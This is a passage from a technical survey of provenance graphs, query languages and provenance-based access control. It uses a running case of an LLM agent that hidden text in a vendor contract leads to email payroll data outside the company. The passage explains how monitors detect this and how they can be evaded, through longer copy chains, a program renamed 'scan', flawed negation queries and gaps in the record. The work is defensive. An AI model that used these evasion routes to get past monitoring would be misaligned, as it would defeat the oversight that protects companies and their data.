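Other PROV software can read these lines, but `result="refused"` is a private convention. `wasInvalidatedBy` records that an entity stopped being available, not that something was refused. Moreau and Missier apply it to a Picasso destroyed in a plane accident and to a beer offer that expired at the end of happy hour.

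### Prompts, model calls and decisions

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV to programs that use language models. An `AIAgent` is a kind of PROV agent. An `AIModelInvocation` is an activity that uses a `Prompt` and a description of the model, and it generates a `ResponseData` entity attributed to the `AIAgent`. Each tool execution is an `AgentTool` activity, connected by `wasInformedBy` to the model calls it relied on. Decisions are ordinary data entities. In the accompanying software, a programmer adds one line above a tool's code to record its inputs and outputs, and a wrapper around the model records prompts and responses.

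The test case comes from a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of possible settings, an analysis routine scores them, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o helps choose one. Each decision feeds into the next, so an error at layer 2 can affect the layers above it. A query that starts from a surprising decision can retrieve the prompt and response behind it, the earlier sensor data and the later decisions it influenced. The evaluation is preliminary because the live link from the sensors to the simulation was still under development. It demonstrates tracing after the fact, and the system does not block anything.

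One of their queries also retrieves "the reasoning behind the decision" from the model's response. Wang and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning may cite a passage the model did not use or omit one it acted on. They call an edge based on such a statement "declared", an edge from the software that runs the agent "instrumented", and an edge from a later judgement by a person or a model "inferred". A monitor that accepted declared edges would rely partly on evidence from the model it is supposed to check.

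Wang and colleagues propose nine relations for LLM agents. Three come unchanged from PROV, four tighten a PROV relation, and two are new:

| Relation | Counterpart in PROV | Meaning for an LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use, Generate, Derive | use, generation, derivation | unchanged |
| Depend-on | use | the source made a difference to a step's arguments or behaviour |
| Trigger | communication | the step would not have occurred without its cause |
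| Update | revision | a new version replaced an earlier one |
| Invalidate | invalidation | a record still exists, but nobody should rely on it any longer |
| Support | none | the content of one item justifies a claim or action |
| Contradict | none | the contents of two items conflict |

Depend-on captures the link between the contract and the draft that the derivation query missed in run B. The model would have written something else without the hidden text, so the draft depended on the contract even though it was not derived from it. Establishing this dependence generally means removing the text and rerunning the model, or tracking how information moved. A monitor deciding on a pending email may not have time for a rerun, and a model whose answers vary could produce a different draft by chance. The monitor can instead rely on Use, which the surrounding software always records, although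 Use, like a may-depend edge, also covers documents that made no difference.

Support and Contradict compare the content of two items, which matters for judging whether an action served the user's intent. PROV can record that the summary in run C was derived from the contract, but it has no relation to record that their notice periods conflict.

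## Writing a policy as a graph query, 2006 to 2024

To enforce the rule "No email may leave the company if its text came from the payroll file", a programmer has to write it as a query on the provenance store, the database that holds the graph. The query language limits what such a rule can require. Some languages cannot test the nodes in the middle of a path, and some can check that a path exists but cannot return it.

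### The path language built for PASS

PASS, the Harvard storage system that traced `sort a > b`, began without a query language. When its builders entered the first Provenance Challenge in 2006, they quickly wrote a search tool called nq. Every team in the challenge answered nine questions about the same brain-imaging workflow. Holland, Seltzer and colleagues report in *PASSing the provenance challenge* (2007) that the lineage of one output image came to nearly 5,000 objects and more than five megabytes of text. The lineage even included the compilation of the programs that processed the image. nq could list an object's ancestors, but the team never implemented the query to find the route between two objects.

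Seven of the nine questions involved paths. *Choosing a Data Model and Query Language for Provenance* (Holland, Braun and colleagues, 2008) explains why the common database languages handled paths badly. A relational database stores a graph as a list of edges, and a query builds paths by joining the list to itself. One team that used Oracle's recursive queries could not answer a question that compared two sets of paths. XML is a tree, so it has no natural way to represent a file made from two others. The Harvard group abandoned a design based on XQuery, the XML query language, after several months of work.

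They then built PQL, the Path Query Language, on an earlier language from Stanford called Lorel. In PQL a path is a value that a query can name, compare and take apart. The payroll question looks roughly like this:

```
select source
from Provenance.file as mail, mail.input+ as source
where mail.name = "email" and source.name = "payroll.csv"
```

The expression `mail.input+` follows one or more `input` edges back from the email. Adding `-of` to an edge's name reverses its direction. A query in Provenance Challenge's *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems (PASS)* uses both features in the expression `cell.WHERE+.CONTAINS-OF`, which traces a database cell back to the cells its value came from, then moves to the files that contain them.

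### Regular path queries

The expression `input+` is a simple regular path query, which most graph languages now support in some form. Let V be the nodes of a graph, Σ the set of edge labels, and E ⊆ V × Σ × V the labelled edges. A regular expression r over Σ describes a set of label sequences, written L(r). The query returns every pair of nodes (s, t) such that the labels on some path from s to t form a sequence in L(r). The operator `/` means "followed by", `|` means "or", `*` means "zero or more times" and `+` means "one or more times".

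A useful lineage query over a PROV record is `(wasGeneratedBy/used)+`. It goes from an entity to the activity that generated it, then to whatever that activity used, and repeats. Later access-control systems named such expressions so that policy authors could reuse them.

To evaluate the query, a program first turns the expression into a small automaton. State 0 is the start. A `wasGeneratedBy` edge leads from state 0 to state 1, and a `used` edge leads from state 1 to state 2, which accepts. Another `wasGeneratedBy` edge leads from state 2 back to state 1. The program then searches the graph while keeping track of the state. In run B, where the LLM agent emailed the payroll to an outsider, the search goes as follows:

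| Edge followed | Node reached | State |
|---|---|---|
| none | `email` | 0 |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | `send` | 1 |
| `used` | `draft` | 2 |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | `write` | 1 |
| `used` | `request`, `vendor`, `payroll` | 2 |

The answers are the nodes reached in state 2, which are `draft`, `request`, `vendor` and `payroll`. The email therefore descends from the payroll. (Before the email goes out, a monitor would start from `draft` instead.)

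The program never needs to visit the same node twice in the same state. The record of run B has ten nodes and the automaton has three states, so the search can visit at most thirty combinations of node and state, of which it visits seven.

### Why lineage queries need recursion

The path from `email` to `payroll` has four edges, so a query without recursion could find it by joining the edge list to itself three times. An attacker can evade this query by making the path longer. If one LLM agent saves the payroll to `notes.txt` and another emails the contents of that file, the path has more than four edges and the query misses it. A query with more joins finds longer paths, but the attacker can evade it by making more copies. Aho and Ullman proved in 1979 that no fixed expression in relational algebra, the core of SQL without recursion, finds all ancestors in every graph.

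AIQL and SAQL, two query languages for security analysts, have this limitation when used to describe an attack as a chain of events. Peng Gao and colleagues published both in 2018. AIQL searches stored audit records, while SAQL monitors a live stream of them and raises alerts, including alerts about unusual statistics. In either language, an analyst can state concisely that a process read one file, wrote another and then contacted an outside address. But the analyst must specify each link of the chain, so an extra copy can break the match. SAQL also raises alerts only after the events have happened, so it could report run B but not stop it.

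### The payroll question in SPARQL, Cypher and Datalog

SPARQL is W3C's query language for RDF, the format in which PROV-O stores provenance. The 2008 version had no paths of arbitrary length. SPARQL 1.1, completed in March 2013, added them under the name "property paths". Suppose the recorder gives each version of a file a `name`. With the lines that declare prefixes left out, the query is:

```
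ASK {
  :email (prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used)+ ?source .
  ?source :name "payroll.csv"
}
```

`ASK` returns true or false, and the variable `?source` can match any version of the file. On run B, the query returns true.

PROV-O defines both relations as special cases of `wasInfluencedBy`, so a query can use the shorter `prov:wasInfluencedBy+` if the store applies this inference. Without the inference, the store contains only the edges the recorder wrote, so the shorter query would return false on run B and the email would go out. W3C's workaround for a single edge uses a variable for the relation and tests whether that relation is a special case of another. The workaround cannot be repeated with `+`, because SPARQL allows variables only at the ends of a property path. The safe options are to list every relation by name or to turn on the inference.

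Cypher is the query language of the Neo4j database. It works on property graphs, in which both nodes and edges can carry attributes:

```
MATCH p = ({name: 'email'})-[:wasGeneratedBy|used*]->({name: 'payroll.csv'})
RETURN p LIMIT 1
```

The arrow matches any number of edges with either label, and the query returns one matching path. GQL, which ISO published as a standard in April 2024, uses much of the same notation.

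Datalog expresses the same question as a set of rules. The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and":

```
dep(X, Y) :- wasGeneratedBy(X, Y).
dep(X, Y) :- used(X, Y).
anc(X, Y) :- dep(X, Y).
anc(X, Y) :- dep(X, Z), anc(Z, Y).
leak :- anc(email, V), name(V, "payroll.csv").
```

The first two rules combine the two kinds of edge. The third makes every direct dependency an ancestor, and the fourth adds the ancestors of direct dependencies. Since `anc` appears on both sides of the fourth rule, the program applies the rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new. On run B it finds `send` as an ancestor of `email` in the first round and `payroll` in the fourth. The process always ends, even on a graph with cycles, because a finite graph has finitely many pairs of nodes. The monitor FORGE also uses Datalog for its policies.

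### When every path must pass a check

Suppose the company has a scanner that strips hidden text from outside documents. The company wants to allow an email that descends from `vendor.pdf` only if every path between them passes through the scanner. In a safe run, the scanner reads `vendor` and produces `clean`, and the model call `write` uses `clean`. In an unsafe run, `write` uses both `clean` and `vendor`.

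A query that looks for a path through the scanner does not enforce this rule, because it finds one in both runs. The rule concerns all paths, and a query language that can only search for a path has to restate it:

*every path from the email to `vendor` passes a scan* = *no path from the email to `vendor` avoids all scans*

In Datalog, using the `dep` relation from before:

```
unscanned(X, Y) :- dep(X, Y).
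unscanned(X, Y) :- dep(X, Z), not scan(Z), unscanned(Z, Y).
allow :- not unscanned(email, vendor).
```

The second rule extends a path only through nodes that are not scans. In the safe run, every path back to `vendor` passes through the scanner, so the program does not derive `unscanned(email, vendor)` and allows the email. In the unsafe run, the edge from `write` directly to `vendor` bypasses the scanner, so the monitor blocks the email.

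The last rule can't be written without `not`. A query without negation can only gain answers as the graph gains edges, but adding the edge from `write` to `vendor` changes the scanner rule's verdict from allow to block. The second rule could avoid `not` if the recorder marked every node that isn't a scan and the rule tested for the mark. The program must finish computing `unscanned` before it applies the last rule. Otherwise, it might allow the email before finding the path that should block it.

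The same method works for any requirement on edge labels that can be written as a regular expression r. The query searches for a path from s to t whose label sequence is outside L(r), and the requirement holds exactly when there is no such path. The sequences outside L(r) also form a regular language, so a regular path query can do this search, although its automaton may be exponentially larger than r.

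SPARQL cannot test whether a node in the middle of a property path is a scan. A company that uses SPARQL can instead have the recorder label the scanner's inputs `:scanned` rather than `prov:used`. The expression `(prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used)+` then cannot pass through the scanner, and the rule becomes:

```
ASK {
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    :email (prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used)+ :vendor
  }
}
```

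SPARQL has a second negation operator, `MINUS`, which removes results that match a second pattern, but only if the two patterns share a variable. W3C gives an example in which `NOT EXISTS` eliminates every result and `MINUS` eliminates none. A policy query might list all pending emails, `MINUS` the pattern that leads from `:email` to `:vendor`. The second pattern names specific nodes instead of using variables, so the query removes nothing and approves every pending email.

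In GQL the condition can go inside the repeated part of the path:

```
MATCH p = ANY SHORTEST (e WHERE e.name = 'email')
  ((x)-[:wasGeneratedBy|used]->(y) WHERE NOT y:Scan)+
  (v WHERE v.name = 'vendor.pdf')
RETURN p
```

If this query returns a path, the monitor blocks the email and can show a reviewer how the contract's text got past the scanner.

All of these rules depend on identifying the scanner correctly. In nq, an anchor ended a search at objects matching a description. Holland and colleagues used an anchor to stop at a program called `softmean`, and noted that it matched any process run under that name, even a different program. An attacker who could name a program `scan` would pass a check written this way. The recorder therefore has to identify the scanner by something the attacker cannot copy, such as a hash of its code.

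### What the queries cost

The search over combinations of node and state takes polynomial time even when the query grows along with the graph, as Bagan, Bonifati and Groz (2012) note in *A Trichotomy for Regular Simple Path Queries on Graphs*. Queries can become much harder when a language allows only simple paths, which visit no node twice, or only trails, which use no edge twice. To enforce either restriction, a program may have to remember every node or edge a partial path has used, as well as where it is now. Cypher 9 searches for trails by default, which keeps the number of answers finite in a graph with cycles.

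For example, a company might ask whether an email descends from the payroll through exactly one declassification, an authorised step that removes a restricting label. With *a* for an ordinary dependency and *b* for a declassification, the expression is *a\*ba\**. Under either restriction, the query is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. The next table gives the cost of this query and some others when the expression stays fixed and the graph grows:

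| Expression | Any path | Trails only | Simple paths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a\** | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| *(ab)\** | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| *a\*bc\** | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| *a\*ba\** | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| *(aa)\** | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Bagan and colleagues proved that for simple paths, every regular expression belongs to one of three classes. Expressions that match only finitely many label sequences are the easiest, because a fixed number of joins can evaluate them. A second class is harder but still easy, equivalent to testing whether any path exists. The rest are NP-complete. Martens, Niewerth and Trautner (2019), in *A Trichotomy for Regular Trail Queries*, proved that trails have the same three classes but that more expressions are easy. In more than 99.8% of the 50 million regular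 path queries they examined in query logs, no label occurred more than once, which is enough to make the trail version easy. The logs do not show whether security policies would be as simple.

Matching the lineage query `(wasGeneratedBy/used)+` with simple paths is easy in a PROV record, although queries of the form *(ab)+* are hard in arbitrary graphs. In PROV, `wasGeneratedBy` always leads from an entity to an activity, and `used` from an activity to an entity. Removing a loop from a matching path therefore leaves a shorter path whose labels still alternate correctly, so any match can be reduced to a simple path.

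In an acyclic graph, the restrictions make no difference to any of these expressions if the query follows every edge in the same direction. Such a path cannot visit a node twice, because the part between the two visits would be a cycle. Every such path is therefore both a simple path and a trail, and the polynomial search gives the right answer even for *a\*ba\**. Consistent with this, Bagan and colleagues prove that simple-path queries take polynomial time on graphs of bounded directed treewidth, a measure of how entangled a graph's cycles are. Acyclic graphs have the lowest possible directed treewidth.

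Both conditions can fail in practice. A PROV record without versioned nodes can contain cycles, for example when two processes read and write each other's files. Holland and colleagues point out that edges about identity can also form cycles, since two files that make up one data set may point to each other. A query can also change direction. The SPARQL path `prov:used/^prov:used` goes from an activity to a file it used, then back to every activity that used that file, including the one it started from. If a repeated expression has to exclude such returns, the query is again restricted to simple paths, and the argument from acyclic graphs no longer applies.

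Even in an acyclic graph, listing every path can take exponential time. Under FORGE's may-depend convention, each model message has an edge to every earlier message in its history. A path from the last of 22 model messages to the first can include or skip each of the 20 in between, which gives more than a million paths. A monitor should therefore check whether a path exists or request a single path. An early draft of SPARQL 1.1 let queries count matching paths, and Bagan and colleagues cite two papers that found this hard in many cases. In the finished standard, a repeated path expression tests only whether two nodes are connected.

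### Returning the path and the data on its edges

The finished standard's approach takes little computation, but it leaves out information that people may need. In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022), a service queries the provenance of automated decisions, such as a rejected credit card application, and turns the results into sentences for the applicant. According to the June 2022 version, SPARQL returns only the two ends of a path, and general graph languages fit PROV poorly because PROV's relations carry data of their own.

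The record of run B contains such relations. The line `actedOnBehalfOf(assistant, user, send)` connects three things, and each `used` line has a place for a time. A basic RDF statement connects only two things and can't hold a time or a third participant, so PROV-O offers a longer form that represents the relation as a node. A use of the payroll then becomes two edges, `prov:qualifiedUsage` and `prov:entity`. A query that follows `prov:used` will miss the payroll if the recorder wrote only the longer form and the store doesn't infer the shorter one. An edge in a property graph can hold the time as an attribute, but it still connects only two nodes. It can also store the third participant's name as an attribute, but a path query can't follow that name to the participant's node.

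Later work addresses parts of the complaint. GQL can return a whole path with the attributes on its edges, as Cypher already could in 2022. Drafts of SPARQL 1.2 let one statement describe another, so an edge's time can be recorded, but property paths in those drafts still return only the nodes at either end. A later version of the paper by Huynh and colleagues gives SPARQL and Cypher as examples of suitable languages. It requires only that a query be able to select records, join them through provenance relations and filter them by attributes such as type or time.

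A yes-or-no answer from SPARQL is enough for a monitor to block run B, but someone deciding whether to release the held email needs to know how the payroll got into it. SPARQL can supply part of this if the query adds a variable for a node between the email and the payroll. The results then list every such node, but they don't show the order of the nodes or which path each one belongs to.

### Negation over an incomplete record

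W3C illustrates `NOT EXISTS` with data that includes a name for Alice but none for Bob. A query for people without a name returns Bob, though he presumably has a name that nobody recorded. The query treats whatever is missing from the data as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. In OWL, the language in which PROV-O is written, a missing statement may by contrast still be true. A company that runs `NOT EXISTS` over PROV-O data therefore relies on the data being complete, which PROV does not guarantee.

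Whether a gap in the record leads to a wrong permission or a wrong refusal depends on the rule:

| Rule | Missing from the record | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| block an email that descends from the payroll | the model's use of the payroll | allow |
| allow an email only if every path from `vendor` passes a scan | the model's use of the unscanned original | allow |
| allow an email only if a manager approved the draft | the approval | block |

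The first two rules allow an email when a search finds nothing, so a lost edge can let a leak through. This is true of the first rule even though its query contains no `not`, because the monitor allows the email whenever the query returns false. The approval rule allows an email only when the record contains evidence of approval, so a lost edge only delays legitimate work. A rule that requires evidence is therefore safer, but a company cannot always write one. For example, no edge records that an activity did not read the payroll.

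Records can also arrive too late. The second version of PASS wrote records to a log, and a separate program moved them into the database once the log grew large enough or sat idle for a while. This delay was acceptable for scientists asking about last week's results, but a monitor querying the database could have missed a payroll read that happened a second earlier and allowed the email.

A monitor can detect some gaps itself. Under PROV, every entity was generated by something, so if an entity has no recorded generation, part of its history is missing. The monitor can block an email with such an ancestor unless the company has listed the ancestor as an original source. This test doesn't reveal a missing `used` edge, because a model call with two recorded inputs looks the same whether it had two or three.

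To cover that case, the recorder has to mark each activity whose list of inputs is complete, and the rule has to block any email with an unmarked activity in its lineage. The software that assembles a model's input can mark a model call, because it supplies all the text the model receives. It cannot mark a shell command, which may open files not named in the command.

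## Access control decided by dependency paths, 2011 to 2016

Most systems decide whether a user may change a file by checking who the user is or which role they hold. Between 2011 and 2016, a research group centred on the University of Texas at San Antonio developed a method called provenance-based access control, which also checks what has already happened to the file. For example, one rule lets a student review a classmate's homework but not their own. The method gives names to path queries over the provenance graph and uses them to decide each request before the action runs.

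### Protecting the graph and deciding by it

A provenance graph can need protection even when the data it describes does not. *Engineering Access Control Policies for Provenance-aware Systems* (Sun, Park and Sandhu, 2013) gives the example of a harmless report whose authorship is sensitive. In *Dependency Path Patterns as the Foundation of Access Control in Provenance-aware Systems*, Nguyen, Park and Sandhu distinguish "provenance access control", which controls who may read the graph, from provenance-based access control, which uses the graph to decide who may act on the data. When they wrote, most research concerned protecting the graph.

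Both problems require a way to refer to a meaningful part of the graph, and the group used named paths for both. For example, a school can define `wasRevisedBy` as the path from a paper to the students who revised it. It can then forbid the paper's author to query that path, or return the revisers' departments instead of their names. The school could also use `wasRevisedBy` in a rule that stops revisers from grading the paper.

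### The parts of the model

*A Provenance-based Access Control Model (PBAC)* (Park, Nguyen and Sandhu, 2012) takes three kinds of edge from the Open Provenance Model, PROV's predecessor. Edges labelled `u` and `g` represent use and generation, as in PROV, and an edge labelled `c` leads from an action to the person who controlled it. A label can also include the type of action, as in `g_submit`.

A request consists of an acting user, an action and one or more objects, as in `(Alice, submit2, hw3)`. `submit2` is a particular action, and `submit` is its action type, which determines the policy that applies. If a request includes several objects, each has an object role that determines where a rule's search starts. For instance, replacing a homework file involves an old version and a new one, and a rule about who uploaded the homework has to start from the old one.

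A dependency name stands for a regular expression over edge labels, the same kind of expression that a regular path query uses. The system stores the names and their expressions in a dependency list. The expressions have this grammar:

```
path ::= edge               one edge label or its inverse
       | name               another dependency name
       | ε                  the empty path
       | path . path        one path, then another
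       | (path "|" path)    either path
       | path*  |  path+  |  path?
```

Before running a query, the system replaces each name with its definition until only edge labels remain. This process ends only if no name is defined in terms of itself, directly or through other names.

Let `reach(o, name)` be the set of nodes that the named path leads to from object `o`, and let bars around a set mean its size. The homework policies in the 2012 model then have this form:

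```
policy ::= allow(au, action, o) ⇒ rule ∧ rule ∧ ...
rule   ::= true
         | au ∈ reach(o, name)   |  au ∉ reach(o, name)
         | |reach(o, name)| = 0  |  |reach(o, name)| ≠ 0
```

Rules that mention the acting user `au` are user-authorisation rules, which test whether that user has, or has not, done something to the object. Rules about the size of a set are action-validation rules, which test whether the object is ready for the action, regardless of who requests it. The system allows the request only if every rule holds.

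Nguyen and colleagues also propose using the graph to find the policy itself. A system could trace a document back to its originator and apply the originator's rules. The base model omits this and assumes the policy is already available.

### The homework case

Alice uploads her homework, replaces it with a better version and submits it. Bob then reviews it. Each change creates a new version, so the graph contains `hw1`, `hw2` and `hw3`:

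```
hw1  --g_upload-->   upload1   --c--> Alice
hw2  --g_replace-->  replace1  --c--> Alice
                     replace1  --u--> hw1
hw3  --g_submit-->   submit1   --c--> Alice
                     submit1   --u--> hw2
rev1 --g_review-->   review1   --c--> Bob
                     review1   --u--> hw3
```

The dependency list contains seven names. Those ending in `Vof` connect two versions of one object, and those ending in `Oof` connect an object to a different one:

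```
wasReplacedVof  = g_replace . u
wasSubmittedVof = g_submit . u
wasReviewedOof  = g_review . u
wasReviewedOby  = g_review . c
wasGradedOof    = g_grade . u
wasAuthoredBy   = wasSubmittedVof? . wasReplacedVof* . g_upload . c
wasReviewedBy   = wasReviewedOof⁻¹ . wasReviewedOby
```

The mark `⁻¹` means that the query follows the path in the opposite direction. Park and colleagues allow a review if the user neither wrote nor has already reviewed the homework, and if someone has submitted it but nobody has graded it:

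```
allow(au, review, o) ⇒
    au ∉ reach(o, wasAuthoredBy)
  ∧ au ∉ reach(o, wasReviewedBy)
  ∧ |reach(o, wasSubmittedVof)| ≠ 0
  ∧ |reach(o, wasGradedOof⁻¹)| = 0
```

Suppose Alice asks to review `hw3`. To evaluate `wasAuthoredBy`, the system goes from `hw3` through `submit1` to `hw2`, through `replace1` to `hw1`, and through `upload1` to Alice. The resulting set is {Alice}, so the first rule fails and the system refuses her request, even though the other three rules hold.

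The path named `wasAuthoredBy` leads to whoever uploaded the first version, who may not be the author. If Bob had uploaded Alice's work for her, Alice could review her own work. Nguyen and colleagues define a similar name, `isAuthoredBy`, for homework that a teammate may revise. Their path returns only the student who first submitted the work, so a rule based on it would stop the teammate from reading the graded copy. Whoever writes the path decides who counts as an author, and someone who reads only the policy won't see that decision.

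Park and colleagues also evaluate a second attempt by Alice to submit `hw3`. She passes user authorisation because she uploaded the homework, but action validation fails because `wasSubmittedVof` leads from `hw3` to `hw2`, which shows that the homework was already submitted. The same rule would let her submit `hw2` again, because a replacement generated `hw2` and the search backwards from it finds no submission. To prevent this, the application must accept requests only for the latest version, or the rule must also search forwards for later submissions.

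### When three reviews are enough

Sun and colleagues add a limit to the homework rules in their 2013 paper, allowing a user to review a homework only if it has fewer than three reviews. With the names above, the extra rule is `|reach(o, wasReviewedOof⁻¹)| < 3`.

Suppose Carol and Dev have also reviewed `hw3`, and Erin now asks to review it. She has neither written nor reviewed it, so she passes both user-authorisation rules. The system then follows `u` edges backwards from `hw3` to the three review actions, and `g_review` edges backwards from those actions to the reviews. A new review is allowed only if there are fewer than three already, so the system refuses Erin, as it would anyone else.

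The refusal can reveal provenance. Sun and colleagues assume that users may see provenance only if a rule permits it, and their rules let the homework's owner, but not other students, see the number of reviews. But if Erin knows that `hw3` is submitted and ungraded, she can infer from the refusal that it has reached the limit.

A review is a descendant of the homework, so this query has to look beyond the homework's ancestors. The ancestors of `hw3` never change, but its set of reviews grows, so the rule works only if the graph is up to date. In the doctoral dissertation *Provenance-Based Access Control Models*, Nguyen (2014) points out that a system typically records an action only after finishing it. If two requests arrive in quick succession when `hw3` has two reviews, the system could approve both, leaving `hw3` with four.

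Nguyen's remedy is to add a temporary record to the graph as soon as the system grants a request, and to delete it once the completed action is on record. The next decision then counts the pending review. But if two decisions run at the same time, each can still read the graph before the other adds its record. To prevent this, the system would have to decide requests about the same homework one at a time.

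### Separation of duties

The rule that stopped Alice from reviewing her own work is a case of separation of duties, the practice of dividing a task among people so that nobody can commit fraud alone. In its static form, an administrator never assigns one person two conflicting roles. The dynamic form lets people hold both roles and restricts what they do with them. Nguyen, Park and Sandhu (2013), in *A Provenance-based Access Control Model for Dynamic Separation of Duties*, note that earlier work on the dynamic form mostly assumed that a history of events was available, without explaining how a system would capture it. They list several versions:

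| Version | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | having two conflicting roles active at once | Student and Reviewer |
| Object-based | conflicting actions on the same object | reviewing one's own homework |
| Operational | doing every step of a task alone | playing both the chief executive and the technology chief in a class project |
| History-based | conflicts that depend on the object, the task and the order of steps | reviewing a homework before its submission |
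| Weighted | acting before earlier steps have enough total weight | grading after too few reviews |

The 2012 graph lacks some of the data these rules need, such as roles, times and weights. The 2013 extension adds them as attribute nodes attached to actions. If Tom, a teaching assistant, grades a homework, the graph might contain these edges:

```
grade1 --actingUser--> Tom
grade1 --activeRole--> TA
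grade1 --weight-->     2
```

Nguyen and colleagues attach the role to the action rather than to the user's session, because one session can involve different roles at different times. If the session node held the roles, a rule could not match each action to the role that applied to it.

In the weighted example, a review by a fellow student counts 1 and a review by a designated grader counts 2. The policy lets a teaching assistant grade the homework once the sum is at least 3. The paper's description instead requires a sum above 3, which would rule out one review of each kind. Each review keeps its original weight. If the school later changes the weights, the policy can use either the old or the new ones.

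Paths also let a rule treat versions of an object as the same object. Alice uploaded `hw1` but asked to review `hw3`, another version stored as a separate node, and a rule that compared only the nodes would have missed the conflict. But paths cannot show that one student holds two accounts, because the graph represents the accounts as two people.

### Writing rules before any graph exists

A system creates its provenance graph only while it runs, but its developers have to write the access rules beforehand, when there are no paths to inspect. They have a list of requirements and perhaps a class diagram. Sun and colleagues introduced the typed provenance model in 2013 so that policy authors could work from these documents.

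A dependency type has the form N(E, C), where N is its name, E the type of node where it starts (the effect) and C the type where it ends (the cause). A primitive type describes a single edge, such as `used(review, Homework)`. A composite type combines others, as in these definitions, with the names simplified:

```
ReviewOn(Review, Homework) =
    generatedBy(Review, review) . used(review, Homework)
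ReviewOn⁻¹(Homework, Review) =
    used⁻¹(Homework, review) . generatedBy⁻¹(review, Review)
```

Two types can be joined only if the first ends at the kind of node where the second begins. An author can therefore define `ReviewOn` before anyone has written a review, and developers can see from the definition which edges the program will have to record. If they later split the review operation into several steps, they can redefine `ReviewOn` and leave the policies that use it unchanged.

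Types would have exposed a mistake in the 2012 homework policies. The grading rule, as Park and colleagues print it, requires `|reach(o, wasReviewedOof)| ≠ 0`, where `o` is the homework. But `wasReviewedOof` starts at a review, so following it from a homework returns nothing, and the rule would block all grading. The rule needs the inverse of `wasReviewedOof`. A program could use types to detect the mismatch between Homework and Review without any graph, although Sun and colleagues left automatic checking to future work.

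A type check would have missed an error in the 2013 paper, however. Under the paper's requirements, a reviewer must not own the homework, but the printed policy has the condition `u ∈ OwnedBy(h)`, which would let only the owner review it. The correct rule and its opposite both compare a user with a set of users, so both would pass the check. Finding such an error requires testing the policy on cases like Alice's request.

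*A Provenance-Aware Access Control Framework with Typed Provenance* (Sun, Park and colleagues, 2016) presents a later version of the model, which uses a separate interpreter to translate each type into the query language of the provenance store. A company that changes its database then needs a new interpreter but can keep its policies. This version also handles requests to read provenance. For example, a user can request `OwnedBy` for a particular homework, and a sample policy grants the request only if the user has graded that homework.

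### Prototypes for XACML and OpenStack

Nguyen and colleagues built a prototype for the 2013 separation-of-duties model on XACML, a standard language and architecture for access policies. In XACML, one component intercepts a request and another decides whether to allow it. The prototype gave the deciding component a new function that looks up a dependency name, turns its path into a SPARQL query and runs the query on a graph in memory. They tested it on a virtual machine with four processor cores and 4 GB of memory.

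The researchers generated artificial homework records in two shapes. In the wide graphs, many people had reviewed one homework, so the query followed many short branches. In the deep graphs, a student had replaced one homework thousands of times, and the query had to trace it back to the original. The queries followed between 2,000 and 12,000 edges. Sun and colleagues report a second test for the 2016 framework, in which 500 copies of one request arrived almost at once:

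| Test | Wide, 2,000 edges | Wide, 12,000 edges | Deep, 2,000 edges | Deep, 12,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one request | 0.014 s | 0.069 s | 0.017 s | 0.718 s |
| 500 requests, total | 7 s | 20 s | 7 s | 80 s |

A single deep request took about 42 times as long on a graph with six times as many edges. A plain graph search would have slowed roughly in proportion to the number of edges, and both papers give the SPARQL software's recursive calls as the likely cause of the extra delay. Few students will replace a homework thousands of times, and most could wait 0.7 seconds for a decision, but the same delay on every file a program opens would make a computer unusable.

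The times cover making the decision but not carrying out or recording the action. Sun and colleagues kept the graph unchanged during the 500 requests, so their test could not show whether simultaneous approvals would break a limit on reviews. They also caution that the results apply to graphs that fit in memory.

Nguyen's dissertation applies the method to OpenStack, open-source software for running a cloud that many customers share. OpenStack's own policies decided requests based on roles and other attributes. With provenance, a customer could require that only the user who created and stopped a virtual machine may delete it. The path `wasOriginallyUploadedBy` traces a virtual machine's disk image back through copies and modifications to the person who uploaded the original.

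Nguyen's prototype extends Nova, the component that runs virtual machines, and Glance, which stores their images. It keeps the provenance graph in separate services, which makes shared records easier to manage but adds network delay to each decision. If each component kept its own records, local decisions would be fast, but a decision in Nova might need records from Glance. Copying each component's records to the other would solve this, but the copies would have to stay synchronised, and an outdated copy could miss an action that should have blocked a request.

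### Observed and disclosed provenance

All these rules assume that the graph contains actions such as `review` and `submit`. An operating system cannot identify such actions by watching files. It records that a process read one file and wrote another, as the Harvard storage system did with `sort a > b`. Sun and colleagues call such records observed provenance. Disclosed provenance comes from a program that reports its own actions in terms its designers chose. Their framework uses only disclosed provenance, because observed provenance is seldom enough to answer questions specific to an application.

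Disclosed provenance lets a rule refer to actions such as uploading or reviewing homework, but enforcement then depends on the application recording those actions correctly. If a bug sometimes stops the homework program from recording a review, the count stays too low and the system allows a fourth review. An attacker who controls the program could record that Bob uploaded Alice's homework, and Alice would pass the authorship test.

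Users can also declare dependencies by hand, for facts the system cannot compute. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three intentions behind such declarations. An inclusive declaration adds an answer to those the system has found, an exclusive declaration replaces all other answers, and a denying declaration removes an answer. An exclusive declaration that Bob wrote `hw3` would let Alice review it, so the system also needs rules about who may declare what. Even an inclusive declaration can be unsafe. Naming Carol as a co-author would stop her from reviewing the homework, but would also let her replace it before submission, because the replacement rule requires the user to be an author. The 2012 base model and the 2016 framework exclude user declarations.

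Observed provenance does not depend on an application accurately reporting which files it opened, provided the operating system records every read. But if one server process handles the whole class's homework, the operating system records that process, running under the server's account, reading and writing everyone's files. The observed graph then contains neither Alice nor Bob, and each new file may appear to descend from all the homework the server has read.

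A company can check the disclosed record against the observed one. If the homework program reports that `review1` used `hw3`, the operating system should have recorded the program reading that file, and a missing read is a reason to refuse the request. For an LLM agent, the observed record can also identify files that a shell command opened without naming them.

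## Blocking operations in the Linux kernel: LPM, CamFlow and CamQuery, 2012 to 2018

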